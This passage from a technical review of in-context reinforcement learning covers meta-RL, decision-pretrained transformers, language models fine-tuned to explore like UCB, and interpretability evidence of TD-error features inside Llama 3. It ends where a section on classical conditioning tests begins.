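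The bandit has none of these gaps if the input holds all 100 choices, because UCB bases its decisions only on its own results. The transformer also coped best with a change on the bandit. UCB treats odd and even arms alike, and a good imitation should do the same. RL² is trained to maximise reward, which encouraged it to favour odd arms. The test was still fairly mild, since even arms had also given rewards in 5 per cent of cases during training.

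Other evidence for learning beyond the training tasks comes from tests with new goals or new robots. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues trained with goals near the centre of the space and tested with goals near the edges, and reward still rose over repeated attempts in Dark Room and both navigation tasks. The search strategy that carried over was hand-written. Kirsch et al. (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, tried to make tasks harder to recognise by passing their training data through random projections, which scramble the numbers so that one task yields many unfamiliar-looking versions. They report in-context learning on simulated robots that were absent from training.

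A sharper test would swap the effects of "left" and "right" in Dark Room after training. The source algorithm starts with random weights, so it would learn the swapped version as easily as the original. A transformer that had learned only to locate goals would keep moving away from them.

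## Training models to explore by meta-learning and fine-tuning

Algorithm distillation copies its exploration from another learner, so it needs a record of that learner's history on every training task. Meta-reinforcement learning doesn't need these histories because it uses only rewards, and neither does a decision-pretrained transformer, which learns from the best action for each training task. The training signal affects what kind of exploration a network can learn.

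| Method | What training improves | What each training task must supply | Why the network explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | Prediction of a learner's next action | That learner's history | The learner explored |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | Total reward over the whole task | Rewards | Information raises later rewards |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | Prediction of the best action | Past interactions and the best action | It draws actions from an uncertain prediction |

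### Reward over a whole task

In November 2016, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) presented similar versions of meta-reinforcement learning. Both used recurrent networks, which process one step at a time and carry information forward in a set of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, the network receives its previous action and the resulting reward. The hidden state persists throughout a task and is cleared before the next one begins.

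During training, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over thousands of tasks. Afterwards the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. The objective is

average over training tasks of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In RL² the sum can cover several attempts at the same task, and the hidden state carries over from one attempt to the next. The best possible total for a task is fixed, so a higher total means lower regret.

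The formula contains no term for exploration, but *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising reward over several attempts implicitly requires exploring quickly, because later attempts benefit from it.

### An episode in which information costs reward

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested this with an 11-armed bandit. One of the first ten arms is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. Arm 11 gives only a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.4 means that arm 4 is the target. Each episode lasts five pulls, and the target changes between episodes. The table shows an episode in which arm 4 is the target, and compares the trained network's strategy with trying the arms in order.

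| Pull | Trained network | Reward | Trying arms in order | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arm 11 | 0.4 | arm 1 | 1 |
| 2 | arm 4 | 5 | arm 2 | 1 |
| 3 | arm 4 | 5 | arm 3 | 1 |
| 4 | arm 4 | 5 | arm 4 | 5 |
| 5 | arm 4 | 5 | arm 4 | 5 |
| Total | | 20.4 | | 13 |

On the first pull, arm 11 gives an average reward of 0.55 and any other arm gives 1.4, so a network trained only on its next reward would avoid arm 11. Over five pulls, starting with arm 11 gives an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the arms in order. With the discount of 0.8 used in training, the total for starting with arm 11 is still higher, at about 12.4 compared with 6.8.

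Thompson sampling never uses this strategy, even when it is given the task's structure, because it chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, and arm 11 is never the best arm.

### Where reward training falls short

In ordinary two-armed bandits, the network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling. It did slightly worse than the Gittins index, which computes a near-optimal strategy from the known distribution of payout rates. When Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance, so the improvement came from the rewards.

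Duan and colleagues compared the methods on larger bandits. The table gives average total reward over 1,000 bandits per row.

| Task | Greedy rule | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 choices | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 choices | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 choices | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

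RL² fell behind the Gittins method on the largest task. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method's rewards. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but training on reward had not produced it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for meta-reinforcement learning to approach the best possible strategy: the network must be expressive enough, and training must reach the global optimum. RL² did not meet the second condition on this task. With 500 choices, it is hard to determine during training which early choice led to a later reward.

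### A strategy fitted to its training tasks

The network learns to explore the family of tasks it was trained on. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained some networks on two-armed bandits whose payout rates always added up to 1, so each result also gave information about the other arm. These networks did about as well as the Gittins index on such tasks, but when the arms were independent, they did worse than networks trained on independent arms. Networks transferred better within the same family, and those trained on rates of 0.25 and 0.75 also did well with rates of 0.4 and 0.6.

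In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) report experiments suggesting that a recurrent agent's hidden state acts as a belief about which of several related tasks the agent is in. Such a belief would be misleading when the true task isn't among those the network has learned to consider.

A strategy fitted to a family of tasks can also be more flexible than a standard learning rule. In another experiment, the payout rates changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network had lower regret than a Rescorla-Wagner learner with the best fixed learning rate. When Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model to the network's choices, the learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes, so the trained network adjusted how quickly it learned while its weights stayed fixed.

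### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, replaced reward training with a prediction task. Their decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, trains as follows:

1. Draw a task, such as a bandit with five arms.
2. Collect a set of past interactions with it, even random ones.
3. Label the set with the task's best action, which the experimenter knows.
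4. Train the transformer to predict that label from the interactions.

The loss is

loss = − Σ log P(best action | first j interactions, current state)

where the sum runs over j, so that the transformer learns to predict from short histories as well as long ones. In a bandit there is no state to consider. In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty history, draws an action from its prediction, adds the result to its input and repeats.

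On bandits with five arms and noisy rewards, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 choices. It also handled noise levels absent from training. Lee and colleagues then trained it on bandits whose arms shared a hidden structure, using histories from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. DPT still learned to use the structure and clearly outperformed the algorithm that produced its data.

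In a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, the grid task with an unmarked goal, DPT was trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. Given a history of random play with an average reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. Algorithm distillation did worse with the same kind of history because it learns to play somewhat better than the history it is given, whereas DPT learns to predict the best action. With no history to start from, DPT solved the tasks faster than algorithm distillation and ended with a higher reward than RL².

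The method's main drawback is that it needs labels. However, it worked nearly as well with labels from agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't need an optimal agent for each training task.

### Why the prediction amounts to Thompson sampling

In the two-button example from the first section, left had a 0.4 probability of being the better button after the first four payouts. Suppose a DPT trains on many two-button tasks in which every success rate is equally likely. The label is "left" in 40 per cent of the tasks that produce those four payouts. The average loss is 0.673 if the transformer gives left a probability of 0.4, 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.984 at 0.1. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards 0.4, which is also the probability that Thompson sampling would choose left.

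In general, the ideal prediction is

P(action a is best | history) = Σ P(task | history) × P(a is best in that task)

where the sum runs over all possible tasks. Thompson sampling draws one task from its beliefs and takes the best action for it, so it chooses a with this same probability. The transformer gets there in one step, without representing beliefs about each task separately. The random draw matters, since always taking the most probable action would remove this source of exploration.

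Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence under several assumptions:

- The transformer has learned the training distribution perfectly.
- The actions in the training histories depended only on what the player had observed, and not on hidden knowledge of the task.
- In tasks with several steps, the transformer also receives its own earlier actions from the current attempt in a special form. Their experiments left this out, so there DPT only approximates Thompson sampling.

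If the training histories came from an expert with hidden knowledge of the best arm, an arm pressed often is probably good, whatever its rewards. A transformer trained on these histories learns to treat presses as evidence that an arm is good. When it later plays by itself, it may treat its own presses the same way, even though they contain no such knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that training on histories biased towards the best arm made the transformer more cautious about arms with few results.

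The result also depends on the training tasks, because they serve as the prior. On an unfamiliar kind of task, DPT amounts to Thompson sampling with the wrong prior. Lee and colleagues' bound on regret weakens as the test tasks become rarer in training, and it does not cover tasks that could never have appeared there.

DPT also inherits a weakness of Thompson sampling. Training a network to predict the best action can't teach it to give up immediate reward for information, as reward training can. In the 11-armed bandit, for example, arm 11 would never appear as a label, so DPT would learn not to choose it.

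### Vintix II and hundreds of tasks

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) scaled DPT to a transformer with 928 million weights. They trained it on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating buildings, and held out 46 more from the same domains. The training histories came from demonstrators with noise added to their actions, and each label was the action the demonstrator would have taken without the noise. Most of the actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, so the model produces each one by gradually transforming random noise.

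A score of 0 per cent matches random play, and 100 per cent matches the demonstrator. Given 2,500 steps of expert play on a held-out task, Vintix II scored 102 per cent in driving, 100 and 92 per cent in two control domains, and 78 per cent in managing building energy use. On held-out tasks in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, it scored 63 percentage points higher than the first Vintix, which used algorithm distillation.

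These scores mostly measure imitation, since the prompt contained expert demonstrations. Starting the model with an empty history, a cold start, tests in-context reinforcement learning instead. In eight of the ten domains, the model scored about as high from a cold start as it did with demonstrations, but it scored lower in Meta-World and in a domain with two robot hands.

Even the good cold-start scores don't show how much the model learned from rewards. On training tasks in four domains, it played nearly as well as the demonstrator from the first attempt, which left it little room to improve. If a held-out task is similar enough to the training tasks, good general habits may be enough to score well without learning from rewards. Running the model with shuffled rewards would show how much it depends on the real ones.

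Polubarov and colleagues describe the model as a posterior sampler and show that its choices become more concentrated as the prompt grows. But the prompts in that test contained expert play, and any model that imitates experts should become more certain as it sees more expert play. The training data also break the assumption about hidden knowledge, because the noisy demonstrators already knew how to do each task. This could lead the model to rely more on actions than on rewards. Polubarov and colleagues say that the model's ability to explore remains limited.

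Vintix II shuffles its history, so the model has no record of which results are recent. This does no harm in a fixed task, but it would make it hard to track changing payouts, which Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' network did.

The model therefore transfers to new tasks within familiar domains, but it needs changes to work in a new domain because each group of tasks has its own input and output layers. For held-out Meta-World tasks, a long memory and reward training may be more promising. *METTA* (2026), a meta-reinforcement learning method, had success rates up to about 40 percentage points higher than competing methods on task families absent from training.

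### Teaching language models to choose like UCB

Small networks have to learn everything about a task from training, while a language model can already read instructions and do arithmetic. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using these abilities, putting UCB's calculations into the prompt and fine-tuning the model on UCB's choices.

Their test suite, BanditBench, has 16 ordinary bandits with 5 or 20 options. The options are either videos with meaningless names or clothes with descriptive names, and the bandits vary in reward type and difficulty. In two more tasks, based on real ratings, the model recommends films to changing users. The models were Gemma 2B and 9B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

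With algorithmic guidance, the prompt lists each option's estimated reward and its UCB exploration bonus. The model only has to add the two and pick the option with the highest total. The table gives each model's win rate, the percentage of comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned clearly more reward.

| Model and prompt | Ordinary bandits | Film recommendations |
|---|---|---|
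| Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw history | 28% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, guidance | 32% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned, raw history | 66% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, raw history | 46% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, guidance | 60% | 64% |
| UCB | 91% | 96% |

Guidance barely helped Flash with ordinary bandits, even though the model then had only an addition and a comparison left to do. Schmied and colleagues saw a similar failure in Gemma 2. Fine-tuning helped Flash much more, and the fine-tuned model outperformed the larger Pro.

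For films, fine-tuning and guidance together raised Flash's win rate to 89 per cent, close to UCB's. But most of the learning happened outside the model, because the guidance came from a separate program that estimated each user's tastes from past ratings. Flash learned to use these estimates. With the raw history instead, the fine-tuned model won only 29 per cent of its comparisons.

Nie and colleagues also tested transfer from easy bandits with 5 options to hard ones with 20. Fine-tuning on the easy ones raised Flash's win rate on the hard ones from 34 to 48 per cent. This doesn't show that the model would explore better in a maze or a program.

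### How imitation of UCB can go wrong

*When Greedy Wins*, which found lower regret but more suffix failures after training, also shows what a model may learn in place of UCB. In one version, Qwen 2.5 7B received a reward of 1 whenever its choice matched UCB's. In 98 per cent of its written reasoning it used a formula that looks like UCB but has a different bonus:

UCB's bonus = C × √(log(all choices so far) / presses of this arm)

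learned bonus = C × √(log(presses of this arm + 1) / presses of this arm)

In UCB, the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing, so the algorithm eventually returns to it. With C = 0.5, an arm pressed four times has a bonus of 0.43 after 20 choices and 0.60 after 300. In the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.32 until the model presses the arm again, so low early rewards can stop the model from ever returning to it.

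The reward encouraged this shortcut. UCB chose the arm with the best average on 83 per cent of its first 50 choices, so a model can match most of them without learning when to explore. The few exploratory choices contribute little to the training signal, although they matter most in the long run.

The model's average results were still good. After 300 choices it had chosen the best arm 86 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for UCB and 63 per cent for the untrained model. Out of 64 runs each, it had suffix failures in six (9 per cent), UCB in three (5 per cent) and the untrained model in none. The comparison with UCB is weak because it rests on so few failures.

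Another version trained the model on written UCB calculations. After training on payouts of 0 and 1, it often miscalculated when rewards were negative, and then ignored its own calculations. UCB works the same way with negative rewards, so the model had not fully learned the algorithm.

### Rewarding language models across several attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning can train language models too. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-4B gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection, which stays in its input along with the failed attempt. Success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, ignoring a smaller discount within each attempt. The comparison model was trained on the same number of attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats each attempt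 separately.

| Share of tasks solved within | Ordinary training: 1, 2 and 3 attempts | Training across attempts: 1, 2 and 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 42%, 44%, 44% | 42%, 52%, 56% |
| Minesweeper | 52%, 55%, 55% | 44%, 66%, 74% |
| Webshop, simulated shopping | 73%, 75%, 75% | 68%, 84%, 89% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the model trained across attempts did worse at first than one given ordinary training and better later, much like the network that gave up reward to pull arm 11. Under the training objective, the later gains outweigh the early loss. In Minesweeper, the model scores 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.36 × 0.08 ≈ 0.60, compared with about 0.54 for ordinary training.

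Learning from failure could explain the gain, but so could more varied attempts. Ordinary training made the model's attempts less varied, and variety alone can raise the share of tasks solved, as in the Game of 24. The reflections do seem to help, though, because without them the share solved fell from 56 to 35 per cent in Sokoban and from 74 to 70 per cent in Minesweeper.

Jiang and colleagues also trained on four kinds of household task in a text-based game and tested on two others. Success rates on the two new tasks were 81 and 50 per cent, compared with 58 and 36 per cent after ordinary training. The new tasks closely resembled the old ones, for example cooling an object instead of heating it.

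### Gains on unseen games

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) provides a harder test of transfer because it trains and tests on different games. Its method, ORBIT, used rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack for training, and a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind for testing. The input holds three attempts at the same task, and the training reward is the number that succeed. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rate on the third attempt alone, so having three chances to succeed doesn't inflate it.

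| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Same games, single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Same games, three attempts together | 55% | 59% |

In the maze, ordinary reinforcement learning also taught the model to try something different after a failure, producing most of the gain seen with ORBIT. After a failed first attempt, the untrained model reached 1.6 new positions on its second, compared with 4.1 after ordinary training and 4.7 with ORBIT.

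In Mastermind, only training across attempts helped. Each attempt allows three guesses and the code stays the same, so a model that remembers its clues effectively gets nine guesses over three attempts. ORBIT seems to have taught the model to carry information from one attempt to the next. However, Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, since both require working out a hidden sequence from clues about earlier guesses.

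A 14B version of the trained model matched GPT-5.2 on average over the two games. GPT-5.2 is much larger but no longer a leading model. Increasing model size helped most on the third attempt. The 14B result is probably slightly inflated, because Lin and colleagues compared sizes using the training checkpoint with the best third-attempt score on the test games.

This is better evidence for a general skill than the other language model studies, but the skill may be remembering and using clues more than learning from rewards. The games describe walls and near misses, which give the model much more information than a score would. Both test games also have a fixed answer, so one clear observation can settle a question, whereas in a bandit a good arm may fail several times in a row. Testing ORBIT's models on the five-button task from Krishnamurthy and colleagues would show whether the training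 also helps when the only feedback is an unreliable reward.

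## What the model computes when it learns from reward

Researchers have to look inside a language model to tell whether it computes prediction errors, because its choices alone can't show this. The most direct evidence comes from Llama 3 70B, a 2024 language model. Other evidence comes from small transformers whose weights researchers either set by hand or trained on simple tasks.

### Recognising a prediction error

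Neuroscientists have the same problem when they look for prediction errors in the brain. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* uses a test by Caplin and Dean that doesn't assume any particular learning rule. Suppose a slot machine gives a reward of 1 with a known probability, and nothing otherwise.

| Chance of a win | Prediction error after a win | Prediction error after a loss |
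|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | – |

A signal that rises with the prediction error must meet three conditions:

- At the same odds, it is higher after a win than after a loss.
- After either result, it is lower if a win was more likely.
- It is the same after a certain win as after a certain loss.

A signal that meets all three conditions is compatible with a prediction error. A signal that tracks only reward fails the third, since it is still higher for a certain win than for a certain loss. One that tracks surprise fails the second, because a loss is more surprising when a win was likely. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* reports a human brain signal, about a third of a second after the outcome, that met the conditions reasonably well.

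A more common method is to fit a learning model to the choices and correlate its prediction errors with internal activity. This is weaker evidence, because different learning models can produce highly correlated errors. Slow changes can also create misleading correlations. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that even weak correlations over time can make neurons appear to represent action values when they don't. In a bandit prompt, prediction errors often shrink as the player learns, so anything in the network that fades as the prompt gets longer may correlate with their size. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* describes a check that compares neural activity with behaviour from other sessions, where any match must be accidental.

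A signal with the right pattern may still not affect the model's choices. To show that the model uses the signal to learn, researchers have to change the signal and check whether later choices change as the learning rule predicts.

### Temporal-difference errors and Q-values

In a task with several steps, an action may pay off only later. A Q-value is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, to expect from taking a certain action in a certain state and choosing well from then on. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, compares the old Q-value with what the next step reveals:

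TD error = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state) − old Q-value

new Q-value = old Q-value + α × TD error

With γ = 0, this is the Rescorla-Wagner model.

Suppose going left from the start leads to an apple and earns nothing, and going right from the apple earns 9 points and ends the attempt. The learner makes these two choices three times, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all Q-values starting at 0.

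| Attempt | TD error on reaching the apple | New value of left at the start | TD error on earning 9 points | New value of right at the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.05 | 2.03 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 2.25 | 7.88 |

On the second attempt, reaching the apple earns no points but produces a positive error, because the apple now leads to something of value. A learner with γ = 0 would never learn to go left at the start, so two-step tasks help distinguish TD learning from the simpler rule.

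### Features in Llama 3 that resemble TD errors

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a task of this kind. The first choice led to an apple or an orange and earned nothing, and the second earned points. Each of the 100 runs kept 30 attempts in one prompt, and the choices in the first seven were random. The 70B model scored clearly above chance and often found the best route, while the 8B version scored at about chance.

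A Q-learning model fitted Llama's choices better than a version with γ = 0 (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). A rule that only repeats earlier choices scored 5,745, worse than random guessing. This test is unfair to repetition, because a rule with an adjustable tendency to repeat matches random guessing when that tendency is zero, so its best fit can't be worse.

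Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study Llama's internal representations. Llama has 80 blocks. Between blocks, it represents each token by 8,192 numbers, and each block adds its output to these numbers. A single number often helps represent several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the numbers into features and then reconstructs the numbers from those features. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total activity of the features, so it learns to use few features at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

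Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block and task. They recorded Llama's activity at the token just before each choice and looked for the feature that best matched the TD errors of a Q-learning model. In the two-step task, the best match was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in the TD errors. In versions where the points or the routes changed midway, the feature jumped when the TD error did, which a feature that only tracked the length of the prompt would not do.

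The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, since it is the best of many candidates across 80 blocks. Demircan and colleagues also averaged the TD errors over the last four steps, and chose four because it fit Llama's behaviour and activity well.

In a second task, Llama read the moves and rewards of simulated Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next moves. Llama didn't choose the moves itself, so this isn't in-context reinforcement learning in the strict sense. It predicted the same moves less well when the prompt showed random rewards, so it did use the rewards.

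The third task had no rewards. Llama read a list of words produced by a random walk through 15 linked words in three clusters, and predicted the next word. TD learning can also work here by estimating how often each word will soon follow another. Llama's features correlated more strongly with the TD errors for these estimates (0.60) than with a simple measure of how improbable each step was (0.18).

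### What switching the features off shows

Demircan and colleagues then set the matching features to zero while Llama did the tasks.

| Task | Correlation with TD errors | Features set to zero | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step choices | 0.58 | one, in block 34 | lower reward, choices less like Q-learning |
| Grid | at least 0.75 | four, in four blocks from block 40 on | worse predictions of the agents' moves |
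| Linked words | 0.60 | one, in block 64 | correct predictions fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

In the word task the ceiling is 25 per cent, because each word has four possible successors. As a control in the other two tasks, Demircan and colleagues zeroed the least correlated features in the same blocks, with little or no effect. In the two-step task they also held the TD feature at −10, and features in later blocks then matched both Q-values and TD errors less well.

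The interventions matter more than the correlations because a correlation shows only that the information is present, not that the rest of the network uses it. The interventions show that later computation depends on the features, but they don't establish what the features represent. A feature for "that went well" would also correlate with TD errors, and removing it would also make Llama choose worse. The control features don't rule this out, since a feature unrelated to TD errors may have little to do with the task. A better control would be a feature that tracks rewards as closely as these features do but doesn't track TD errors.

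Raising and lowering the feature would be a sharper test. If the feature carries a TD error, raising it after a particular outcome should make Llama more likely to repeat the action that led there, and lowering it should make that less likely. Larger changes should have larger effects, and the probabilities of other actions should change much less. Prompts with stated odds could also test Caplin and Dean's three conditions.

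The results also leave open whether Llama stores a value and corrects it after each outcome or reprocesses the whole history before each choice. The averaging in the comparison fits the second possibility at least as well, especially since the errors in the grid and word tasks used the entire history. Demircan and colleagues didn't trace how the network produces these features. They note that each autoencoder applies only to its own task and that they studied only one family of models.

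Prediction errors can also concern something other than rewards in the prompt, such as whether the model will solve a mathematics problem. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for signals of this in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They use "value neurons" for numbers in the network that predict success, and "dopamine neurons" for numbers that track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph of reasoning to the next. Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer of a Qwen 2.5 7B model to zero cut its accuracy from 75 to 20 per cent, averaged over four layers. Setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference.

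Accuracy on two tests of factual recall barely changed, which suggests that the neurons do something specific to reasoning. But Xu and colleagues warn that the neurons may overlap with unusually large numbers in the network, so damage alone doesn't prove that they represent value. The model also received no rewards in its prompt, so the study concerns its estimate of its own success, not learning from past outcomes.

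### How one attention layer can update values

Another line of research starts from a learning rule and derives weights that would implement it. Most of this work uses linear attention, which omits softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive fractions that sum to 1. Without softmax, the scores can be negative, so a score can itself be a prediction error.

In May 2026, Liang and Lai, in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, used this to build a one-layer transformer that carries out SARSA. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action actually taken instead of the highest value available. The input has one column for each past step, containing numerical descriptions of the action taken and the next action, and the reward. The last column holds the current values. The layer then works as follows:

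1. The query and key weights combine each past step with the current values, so that its attention score is reward + γ × value of the next action − value of the action taken. This is the TD error.
2. The value weights pick out the description of the action taken and multiply it by the learning rate α.
3. Attention multiplies each description by its TD error and averages over the n steps.
4. The layer adds the result to the current values in the last column.

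If each action has its own entry in the list of values, the update is

change in an action's value = (α / n) × (sum of the TD errors of the steps that took that action)

In the apple example, suppose several such layers in a row process only the first attempt. It has two steps, so with α set to 1, α / n is 0.5. The first layer raises the value of going right at the apple to 4.5. The second layer, using the same two steps, produces values of 2.03 for left at the start and 6.75 for right at the apple. The third raises these to 4.05 and 7.88. These values exactly match the earlier table, where the learner needed three attempts to reach them. More layers can therefore replace repeated attempts, as long as the history stays in the input.

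Liang and Lai also built a layer for actor-critic learning, which keeps separate numbers for how good each state is (the critic) and how strongly to prefer each action (the actor). One TD error adjusts both. The input must already include how each preference affects the probability of the action taken. When they supplied only raw descriptions of the actions, the trained layer no longer recovered the exact update for the actor.

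### Training a layer to copy the update

These constructions show what a network can compute, but training might not find such weights. Liang and Lai therefore trained the layer to reproduce SARSA's updates, using the squared difference between its output and the correct update as the loss. Many sets of weights give the same loss, because doubling the product of the query and key weights and halving the value weights leaves the output unchanged.

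They prove that training converges to one of these solutions exponentially fast if it starts close enough. The proof assumes that:

- rewards, action descriptions and current values stay within fixed limits
- the training tasks vary enough to reveal an error in any of the relevant weights
- errors in the two sets of weights don't cancel each other out
- certain weights that should be zero start at zero
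- training takes infinitely small steps on the average loss over all tasks

In the experiments, the relevant weights reached the predicted pattern from small random starting values. Training used 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. On 100 new tasks, a program repeatedly gave the transformer the latest 20 steps and used the updated values to choose the next actions. Rewards rose almost exactly as they did with SARSA. The trained layer also matched SARSA in a cliff-walking task unlike those in training, and it found the shortest safe path.

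The network learned the update because its training targets contained it. As with algorithm distillation, this is less surprising than finding the same computation in a network trained for another goal.

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024), transformers with linear attention learned to predict the value of a state from a record of steps and rewards, without seeing any updates to copy. Their trained weights made each layer carry out one step of temporal difference (TD) learning. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) write in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier theory showed that training would stay within a certain set of weights once it reached that set, but not that it would reach it. They prove that the TD weights are among the best possible solutions for several training losses. Training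 could still miss them or find another equally good solution.

### Softmax attention

Liang and Lai's construction doesn't work with softmax, which deployed language models mostly use. The construction requires a negative score to lower a value after a disappointing result, but the shares softmax assigns can't be negative. Their softmax version fell short of SARSA, as did a version with a single attention head that replaced negative scores with zero. A version with two such heads succeeded, probably because one can handle positive errors and the other negative ones.

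Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, avoid the problem by putting the TD errors in the values that attention adds up. The attention shares then only measure how similar each past state is to the current one:

new value of the current state = old value + Σ (share of past step k × TD error of step k)

Two heads update the necessary information, one for the value of each state and the other for the value of the next state.

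Xie and colleagues prove that the values approach the true ones as the network gets more layers and a longer history, provided that more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention goes to earlier visits to the same state. With γ = 0.9, that is more than 95 per cent, so the network has to tell the states apart almost perfectly. The guaranteed reduction in the remaining error is then less than 5 per cent per layer, so more than 46 per cent could be left after 15 layers, although the actual error may be smaller. In simulations of 300 random tasks, a 15-layer network with hand-set weights became more accurate as its history grew.

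When Xie and colleagues trained a three-layer version, its weights developed the expected pattern, positive for the reward and the next value and negative for the old value. They had fixed some of the other weights in advance, which made this solution easier to find. The network estimated values but didn't choose actions, so the result covers only part of in-context reinforcement learning.

### A trained transformer without TD learning

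Training can also produce a good learner that doesn't use TD errors. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained three-layer transformers with softmax attention to predict the best action from a record of exploration, much as a decision-pretrained transformer does. The tasks were 5 × 5 grids and branching mazes, with a new reward location each time. In a new grid, the transformer often went straight to the reward after seeing it once. It collected more reward than Q-learning agents trained on the same record.

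The network Fang and Rajan studied apparently worked out a map and may not have used values, even though they could read the value of each grid position from its activity. The match was better when they calculated value from the straight-line distance to the reward instead of the number of moves available to the agent. The network's activity also contained the angle from its current position to the reward, and it seemed to choose its direction from that angle. In the mazes, they could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the whole route.

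The network didn't seem to plan a path when it chose, either. Blocking its attention to the places between its position and the reward did not prevent correct choices. In the mazes, it had already marked the steps on the path from the entrance to the reward while processing the record. At a marked place it could look up the right turn, and elsewhere it usually went back towards the entrance.

The match with Q-values in Llama's grid task calls for caution because the goal stayed in one place. Q-values therefore depended largely on distance from the goal, and a feature for position could account for part of the match. The two-step task avoids this particular problem because it has no spatial layout.

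### From small networks to language models

Liang and Lai's layer receives its values and past steps in a fixed layout and learns from examples of the correct update. A language model has to extract the same information from ordinary text, and it was originally trained only to predict the next token. TD learning may help with this, as Demircan and colleagues suggest, but Fang and Rajan's networks show that other methods can solve similar tasks.

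*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) also uses a two-step task. It groups features from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B models by the tasks that activate them. The activity of these groups predicted brain scans of ten people playing the two-step task, with an average correlation of 0.355, barely above the 0.344 for a more ordinary set of language model features. The groups also helped improve a model of human choices. Sun and colleagues did not look for TD errors inside the language models, so their results don't show whether the models compute them.

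If a model such as Llama works like Xie and colleagues' network, some of its attention heads should attend mainly to earlier visits to the current state and pass on the errors from those visits. Reversing the sign of what such a head passes on for a single past outcome should then reverse that outcome's effect on the next choice.

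## Classical conditioning tests and the risk that the model already knows them

Twentieth-century psychologists inferred learning rules from behaviour by designing experiments in which different rules predict different behaviour. Many of these experiments use classical conditioning, in which a subject learns that a cue predicts an outcome. Researchers can easily rewrite them as text for a language model. However, psychology textbooks describe the famous experiments and their results, so a model may have learned the results during training, before it reads the first trial.

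### How conditioning differs from a bandit

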